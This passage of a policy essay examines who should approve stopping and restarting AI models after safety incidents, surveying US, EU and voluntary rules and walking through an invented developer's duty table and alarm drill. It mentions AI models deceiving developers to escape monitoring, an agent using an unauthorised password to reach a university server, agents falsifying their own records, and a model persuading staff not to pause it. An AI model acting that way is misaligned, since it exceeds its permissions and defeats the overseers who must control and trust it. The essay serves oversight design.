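Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Loss of control of a model or theft of its weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count without hurting anyone, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody, as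 far as is known, so whether it qualified probably depends on how lawyers interpret the deception category.

SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers, but only those whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. A safety researcher would qualify, while an operations engineer who thinks a run restarted too early might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Large developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel and pass reports to their officers and directors at least quarterly. Staff can therefore reach the board without going through the research division, although a quarterly report would arrive too late to affect a restart planned for next week.

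New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The version that legislators passed in 2025 would also have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law dropped this ban, which was the closest the bill came to a rule on when a developer must keep a model switched off.

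Illinois' SB 315 concerns audits, which address a weakness in laws based on published frameworks: a framework is of little use if nobody checks whether the company follows it. An auditor could pick several halts from the past year and check who approved each restart and on what evidence. But if the company's framework doesn't mention restarts, the auditor might have no rule to audit against and might find only that the company broke no promise.

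### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It is voluntary and has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit.

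The accord addresses oversight and review more than the decision to stop or restart a particular system. A board committee and an outside auditor could improve that decision, but only if the company tells them about restarts. OpenAI already had a board safety committee in July 2026, but its account of the July 7 restart doesn't mention the committee. The accord would have been more useful if it had required companies to notify the committee before restarting a system after a serious incident.

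### Voluntary standards

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, published in 2023, is voluntary. One of its recommended outcomes, Manage 2.4, says that organisations should have a way to override, disengage or deactivate AI systems whose performance or results are inconsistent with their intended use. They should assign responsibility for doing so to people who understand that they have it. This addresses the kind of confusion that delayed OpenAI's halt on September 20.

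NIST's accompanying *AI RMF Playbook* advises organisations to preserve evidence, analyse the root cause of a deactivation and set criteria for redeploying the parts they have updated. It doesn't specify who should apply those criteria or whether that person should be independent of the team that made the repair.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for managing AI, and organisations can pay an outside body to certify that they meet it. Clause 5.3 requires top management to assign and communicate responsibilities and authorities for the relevant roles. Someone must make sure that the management system meets the standard, and someone, possibly the same person, must report to top management on how well it works. A certificate therefore shows that a company has assigned its roles, but not who can restart a model.

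The Australian Government's *Guidance for AI adoption* advises organisations to name the people accountable for every AI system, including its testing and human oversight, and to define each person's authority. Those who may intervene in a system or terminate it should receive training. Organisations should also decide in advance what would justify ending a system's use, who would oversee this, and how critical work would continue without the system.

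Under the guidance, the accountable person should authorise the system in writing before deployment and give reasons based on the test results. A company could easily apply the same rule to a restart. But the accountable person may also be the manager who wants the system restarted. For higher-risk uses, the guidance recommends only an independent review of the tests. The reviewer reports any problems to that same person and can't block the decision.

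### Who must approve a restart?

None of these laws and standards specifies who in a company must approve a restart after an incident, but several have rules that could affect the decision.

| Rule | Whom it binds | When it applies | Closest it comes to a restart rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Mostly from December 2027 or August 2028 | A new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" |
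| Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Developers that signed it | Commission enforcement since August 2026 | The developer must judge the risk acceptable before proceeding |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Since January 2026 | Large developers must follow their published framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the largest models | From January 2027 | A published framework, as in California |
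| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Since September 2026 | The companies' own internal controls |
| NIST's AI framework | Organisations that choose to use it | Since 2023 | Suggested criteria for redeployment |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that adopt it | Since 2023 | Management must assign authority for relevant roles |
| Australian guidance | Organisations that choose to use it | Already available | Written authorisation before deployment |

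The conformity assessment in the first row checks that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The provider must repeat it if a change that it hadn't planned for in the original assessment affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Retraining a model might well require a new assessment, but restarting an unchanged model after a false stop would not. For most uses in Annex III, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so the same company can repair, assess and restart the system.

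Lawmakers have good reasons not to specify who approves a restart. A company with ten employees has no chief risk officer, and a law that named a particular job title would soon be out of date. But a law can require each company to designate an approver of its own choice. The US offshore rules on ultimate work authority and the NRC's demands after Salem both work this way. An AI law could require developers to give the regulator their restart criteria and the approver's job title, perhaps confidentially, and to report when they depart from either.

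The laws also offer little protection to the person who orders a stop. SB 53 protects some employees who report a danger, and the Code of Practice discourages retaliation against them, but these provisions may not cover an engineer who halts an expensive run without reporting anything. If the alarm turns out to be false, she may have to rely on her employer's policy, without the legal protection that US offshore workers have.

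## How can the division of duties be written down and tested?

Since the law lets each company choose the approver, the company has to write the rule itself and then check whether staff would follow it at night. The second step is easy to neglect. In an account published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had formal response plans, with escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call rotations across functions. About seven months later, its on-call staff advised letting the June 27 test continue.

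### An illustrative arrangement

Fernhill is an invented AI developer with about 500 employees. It sells one model to businesses and is training the next. It has safety, security and operations teams, a general counsel, and a board with a safety committee. Its chief risk officer runs neither research nor products, and her bonus doesn't depend on any launch date. The table is an illustration and doesn't describe any real company's rules.

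| Decision | Who decides | Who must be consulted | Who can block it | Who is barred from deciding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop one workload | Any engineer on call for safety, security or operations | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Widen the stop | The incident commander for 12 hours, then the chief risk officer | Operations, about what depends on the system | Nobody | Leaders of the affected project |
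| Preserve evidence | A security investigator | Safety, about which model records to keep | The incident commander, while harm continues | The team that ran the workload |
| Tell outsiders | The general counsel, or the incident commander if the warning is urgent | Security, about what the warning might reveal | Nobody | Leaders of the affected project |
| Approve a limited restart | The chief risk officer | The incident commander, the investigator and operations | The head of safety or the head of security | The author of the repair and leaders of the affected project |
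| Approve a full restart | The chief risk officer | The same people, and an outside reviewer | The head of safety, the head of security or the board's safety committee | The author of the repair and leaders of the affected project |
| Review the whole incident | A reviewer appointed by the board's safety committee | Everyone who took part | Nobody | Anyone who made a decision during the incident |

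Nobody can block a stop, but either of two people can block a limited restart. The chief risk officer needs their judgment because she probably can't tell for herself whether retraining has worked. The chief executive may overrule a refusal only if Fernhill alone would bear the loss. If outsiders could be harmed, only the board may overrule it.

After a false alarm, a second on-call engineer from another team can check the logs and release the workload.

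Fernhill also uses the stopping rule to list in advance the signs that justify a stop. In August 2026, OpenAI promised something similar for its training runs. It plans to set severity thresholds that separate misbehaviour needing immediate containment from misbehaviour that staff can correct during the run or before the next one.

### One alarm, from Monday to Friday

At 02:10 on Monday, a monitor reports that an agent in an overnight coding test may be using a password nobody gave it. This monitor is often wrong, so Fernhill gives a person ten minutes to check. The paging system calls the safety engineer on duty, who sleeps through the call, and five minutes later calls her deputy, a security engineer, whose phone is in another room. Nobody has answered by 02:20, so software cuts the test off from the model, following Fernhill's rule that an unanswered serious alert ends the workload.

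The deputy sees the missed call at 02:26 and checks that the automatic stop worked. She then becomes incident commander, since Fernhill gives that role to the first on-call engineer who answers. By 02:50 she knows the password is real and that the agent found it in a shared folder. Customers' agents run on the same model and may behave the same way, so she wants to switch off all agents.

The on-call operations engineer objects that one odd test is too little evidence for a wider stop while customers' agents in Singapore are processing mid-morning orders. A safety researcher disagrees because those agents use the same weights. Under the table of duties, the commander must consult operations, but operations can't block her. The engineer still improves the decision by pointing out that she can turn off the agents' tools and leave ordinary chat running. She does this at 03:05. If the chief risk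 officer hasn't reviewed the wider stop by 15:05, it stays in place and the decision passes to the officer's deputy.

At 03:30 operations wants to wipe the test machine and reuse it. The investigator copies it first and finds that the agent logged in to a university's server. The commander phones the university at 04:30 without waiting for the general counsel, who starts on the legal notices when he wakes. A rested commander takes over at 09:00 with a written handover. The chief risk officer reviews the stop at 11:00 and leaves it in place.

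On Tuesday the engineer who maintains the shared folder deletes the password, closes the agents' route to the internet and tests both changes. She asks to approve the repair herself because nobody understands it better and customers are waiting. The investigator consults her, but the rule bars her from approving the repair. A security engineer from another project tests it and finds the same password in a backup that agents can also read. This case is invented, so it illustrates how the rule could help but is no evidence of how often it would.

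On Wednesday, safety researchers repeat the test 200 times with harmless passwords planted in the folder. The agent uses a planted password in six of the runs, and the monitor catches all six attempts. Six attempts are too few to show that the monitor is reliable, because one that missed a quarter of such attempts would still catch six in a row about 18 percent of the time. The head of safety therefore blocks a full restart and agrees to a limited one.

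One of her researchers thinks even that is too early. On Thursday he sends a written objection to the board's safety committee. The objection doesn't delay the limited restart, but Fernhill must answer it before a full restart.

At 10:00 on Friday, the chief risk officer reads the restart file and approves coding tests on machines without internet access, but customers' agents still cannot use tools. Her approval expires after two weeks, or sooner if new evidence undermines a claim she relied on. The early-expiry condition is adapted from *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), which suggests defining an incident as any event that weakens a claim in an AI system's "national security case", a document the developer would write before release.

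### Deputies, permissions and records

Fernhill names two deputies for every role, but extra deputies have limited value. If each person misses one page in ten and their misses are independent, all three miss the same page one time in 1,000. If the paging service also fails one time in 100, the chance that nobody answers rises to about 1.1 percent, and a fourth person would hardly change it. A second way of calling people helps more, as does a default action that takes effect when nobody answers.

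The default when nobody responds depends on the decision. If nobody answers an alert, the workload stops. If nobody approves a restart, the system stays off. If the general counsel can't be reached, the deputy sends any notice required by law.

Technical permissions have to match the table, so once a quarter Fernhill asks people who are barred from restarting a system to try restarting a dummy workload. It also asks every on-call engineer to stop one. If a barred person succeeds or an engineer fails, Fernhill has found a mistake in the permissions before a real incident.

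Fernhill's incident log records who decided what, when, on what evidence and over whose objection. Responders can add entries but can't change or delete them, and internal auditors hold the only administrator account. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, propose a similar record, which people would write before acting and which would name anyone who overrode a warning. The public summary would leave out the names of people who objected, so that junior staff can object without being penalized. They also argue that the system watching an agent, never the agent itself, should record what the agent did; OpenAI's agents falsified some of their own records in July 2026.

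A route to the board is useful only if someone has to reply. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, distinguishes channels that only report a disagreement from those that require a resolution. Her model is a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission procedure in which a three-person panel hears the objection. Ideally, the panel members have technical expertise and work outside the objector's chain of command. Objectors can appeal, and those who want to stay anonymous can have a surrogate speak for them. She notes that fear of retaliation has often kept government staff from using such channels.

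Fernhill copies the panel and gives it five working days. This lets any employee delay a full restart by a week, which could be expensive if people objected carelessly. The panel may therefore dismiss an objection within a day if the restart file already answers it.

### Rehearsals and measures

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends both operational exercises and tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an invented incident. Its suggested scenarios include a stolen model and a compromised training pipeline. Staff can discover through discussion that two people both think they are in charge, but not that a phone is on silent or that a stop command no longer works. Fernhill therefore also holds an unannounced night drill each quarter, in which staff actually stop a harmless workload.

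A drill needs a target time. Hastings-Woodhouse describes CRITIC, the US government's system for urgent intelligence warnings. In its first year, the system cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Officials still rehearse it, aiming to deliver a simulated message in under ten minutes. The early improvement came with a new communications system, so it is weak evidence of what the drills add.

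Restarts need rehearsals too. Once a year, Fernhill gives the chief risk officer a restart file with a planted flaw, such as test results from the wrong version of the model. If she approves it, the company learns, without anyone getting hurt, that she isn't checking the evidence closely enough.

Fernhill tracks three measures, each of which can mislead.

| Measure | How Fernhill counts it | How it can mislead |
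|---|---|---|
| Time to stop | Minutes from the alert to the model's last output, split at the moments when someone answers and when someone decides | The average hides the slowest case |
| Share of false stops | Stops after which two people from different teams agree that nothing crossed a boundary, divided by all stops | A low share may mean that staff wait too long |
| Restarts reversed | Restarts that the company halts again within 90 days because of the same or a related fault | Zero means little when there have been few restarts |

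Splitting the time to stop into stages shows where the delay is. OpenAI's delay on September 20 came after someone had answered the alert, so faster paging would barely have shortened it. The slowest stop should also be recorded separately, because an average hides it. If nine stops take five minutes each and one takes three hours, the average is 22.5 minutes.

A company will have few serious restarts, so it should be slow to conclude from a run of successes that its restarts are reliable. Even if each restart had a 26 percent chance of failing, the company would have about a 5 percent chance of ten successes in a row. Planted flaws help because Fernhill can test with them more often than it has real incidents.

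Rosenbacke and colleagues warn against judging performance by the number of stops, since frequent stops could mean either careful supervision or poor control earlier on. They think the most informative number is how many decisions changed after a challenge, before a stop was needed. They would also record the time between a warning sign and an adequate assessment of it, which was about two months in OpenAI's case, from May to July 2026. That interval is hard to track in real time because investigators often recognise the first sign only in hindsight.

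None of these numbers should affect anyone's bonus, or engineers might let a doubtful run continue to keep the share of false stops low.

### How published proposals divide the work

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) is an early and detailed proposal for handling dangerous models after release. It describes responses ranging from blocking individual users to shutting a model down, and a process of preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. It recommends giving the process one clear owner and suggests a *security operations centre*, a team that typically works around the clock. It calls the division of authority "out of scope", but advises companies to define it and to plan for decision-makers who are unavailable.

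One of their scenarios shows why a single owner is attractive. At 1 a.m., a model starts giving users answers unrelated to their questions. An automatic limit cuts off everyone except a small group of essential users. By 5 a.m., the security team concludes that somebody is tampering with requests. The chief executive and the head of information security are asleep, so the team's leader consults the written plan and shuts the model down without asking them. Fernhill's commander has the same power, and she could also have used it earlier, while the essential users were still receiving bad answers and nobody knew why.

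After the shutdown in O'Brien and colleagues' scenario, the same team finds the cause and decides to keep the model off. This works there because the team is cautious and correct. In another of their scenarios, "Company C" tests a repaired model, may ask outsiders to certify the results, and then restores service, but no specific person or team approves the restart. O'Brien and colleagues want an "extremely high bar" for redeploying a model that could cause a catastrophe, and one option they give is to ban redeployment until independent reviewers agree. Fernhill keeps their single coordinator for the emergency and gives the restart to someone else.

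Hastings-Woodhouse describes an arrangement closer to Fernhill's, although it is for a possible US government project to build AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. In that project, any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. The staff who ordered the halt might have to justify it in writing within an hour. If nobody resolved the concern at a lower level, a board of technical experts would decide whether to resume. Fernhill's directors are part-time and few of them could judge a repair, so they can block a full restart but don't approve each one.

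Hastings-Woodhouse also suggests that one designated person should carry out every pause and have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it talks them out of pausing it. The precaution is easy to adopt, but a single person can miss a call, so the role would need deputies who follow the same rule. She acknowledges that giving everyone the power to halt could invite sabotage, and thinks that requiring senior approval for pauses longer than an hour would reduce the risk.

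Rosenbacke and colleagues would probably say that Fernhill has kept too much power inside the company. They want an independent supervisor who can halt certain actions, such as releasing a model above a stated capability level. The supervisor wouldn't report to the chief executive, and a fund shared by several AI companies would pay for the role. Fernhill's outside reviewer can only advise. An outside veto would offer more protection when a whole company wants to restart, but it requires a contract and a body to employ the supervisor, and neither exists yet. As a first step, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask companies to publish who holds each power, with named people, dates, numbers, and a stop that staff have used or tested, because they consider an untested stop "a claim, not a fact". Fernhill could start next week by publishing its table.

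Xiyue (2026), in *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident*, divides the work by time. The developer preserves evidence in the first six hours, independent evaluators then check its account, and on the second day accountable officials, advised by experts, decide what to do. Xiyue presents the forum post as an early-stage proposal. Its most practical suggestion for a restart file is a preliminary report that separates investigators' observations from their inferences, ranks the possible explanations and records disagreements.

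Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, says the developer's technical, legal and security teams mainly lead incident response. It recommends written plans and tested escalation procedures, but doesn't say who should approve a restart. Gruetzemacher (2026) observes that very little work covers what to do once an AI system is operating outside human control.

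### A company too small for four teams

A developer with 12 employees can't staff four teams or keep three people on call, but it can still separate the duties that matter most. Any employee may stop any workload, and one named person coordinates each incident, much as O'Brien and colleagues suggest. One person writes the repair and a different person must approve the restart. The company's lawyer or accountant can hold the administrator account for the log.

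In a small company, everyone may want to restart the system. Two founders who are about to run out of money, for example, are poor checks on each other. After an incident that affected outsiders, the company could require an outside engineer to agree before it restarts the system, and pay her a fixed annual fee whatever she decides. She would need access to the logs and a working copy of the model, which the company should arrange in advance.

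A small company can also reduce the decisions it has to make at night. If nobody is on call after 7 p.m., it can run risky agent tests during working hours and have software end them at closing time. This slows the work but costs less than hiring a night shift.

### When another firm supplies the model

A bank or hospital that uses another firm's model controls only part of the process.

| Decision | The bank or hospital | The supplier |
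|---|---|---|
| Stop | Can end its own use | Can halt the model for every customer |
| Preserve evidence | Holds its own inputs, the model's answers and records of what staff did with them | Holds the weights, training records and internal logs |
| Repair | Can change its own instructions and settings | Controls changes to the model |
| Restart | Decides whether to use the model again | Decides whether to offer it again |

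There are therefore two restarts, and the supplier's should not automatically trigger the customer's. Suppose a bank uses a chatbot to contact people who have missed loan payments, and the chatbot starts threatening some of them. The bank disconnects it, and a week later the supplier announces a repair. Like Fernhill's engineer, the supplier wrote the repair and wants it accepted. The bank's risk officer should decide whether to reconnect the chatbot, after staff have tested the new version on several hundred past conversations. The head of collections should be consulted but barred from deciding, because her targets depend on the chatbot.

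The bank can do this only if it has arranged the necessary rights. Duffus and May point out that a named owner inside a bank has no real authority over a supplier's model unless the contract grants it. They suggest terms that require the supplier to report incidents promptly, give the bank some visibility into the model and its data, pass on complaints that suggest a fault, and announce changes to the model. In a survey of 230 US banking professionals by their employer, Wolters Kluwer, about 72 percent said they felt least prepared for either reporting AI failures to regulators or procedures for shutting models down. Wolters Kluwer sells compliance services, so it benefits when banks worry about this.

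A bank also needs a list of the agents it might have to stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a register in which every agent has a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions that purpose needs, and an expiry date. They cite a survey in which 82 percent of organisations found agents running that nobody had approved, but they caution that the figure is rough and that a vendor of control tools commissioned the survey.

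Hospitals face the opposite problem when the supplier halts the model. O'Brien and colleagues advise suppliers to contact safety-critical customers first and to agree on fallbacks with them in advance. A supplier may also keep the service running for these customers while cutting off everyone else. But a hospital can't rely on being exempt, because in one of the paper's scenarios the supplier cuts off safety-critical customers too, in case attackers take over their accounts.

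The fallback for a halted AI system may have to last for weeks. In-Q-Tel's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) warns that it can take that long to understand why a system failed, and recommends that every system have a short-term containment plan before deployment, describing what to do with the system in the meantime. A hospital that uses a model to summarise patients' notes might manage without it for a day by asking doctors to stay late, but for three weeks it would need a different plan, such as hiring temporary staff or summarising only the most urgent cases.

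Hospitals will want contracts that guarantee a working service, while suppliers need the freedom to halt a dangerous model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest exceptions to uptime guarantees for such emergencies, so that a supplier doesn't restart the model too early to avoid paying compensation. A hospital could accept the exception in return for an immediate phone call and help switching to the fallback. A small hospital that lacks the bargaining power to get even that should use the model only for work its staff could take over the same day.
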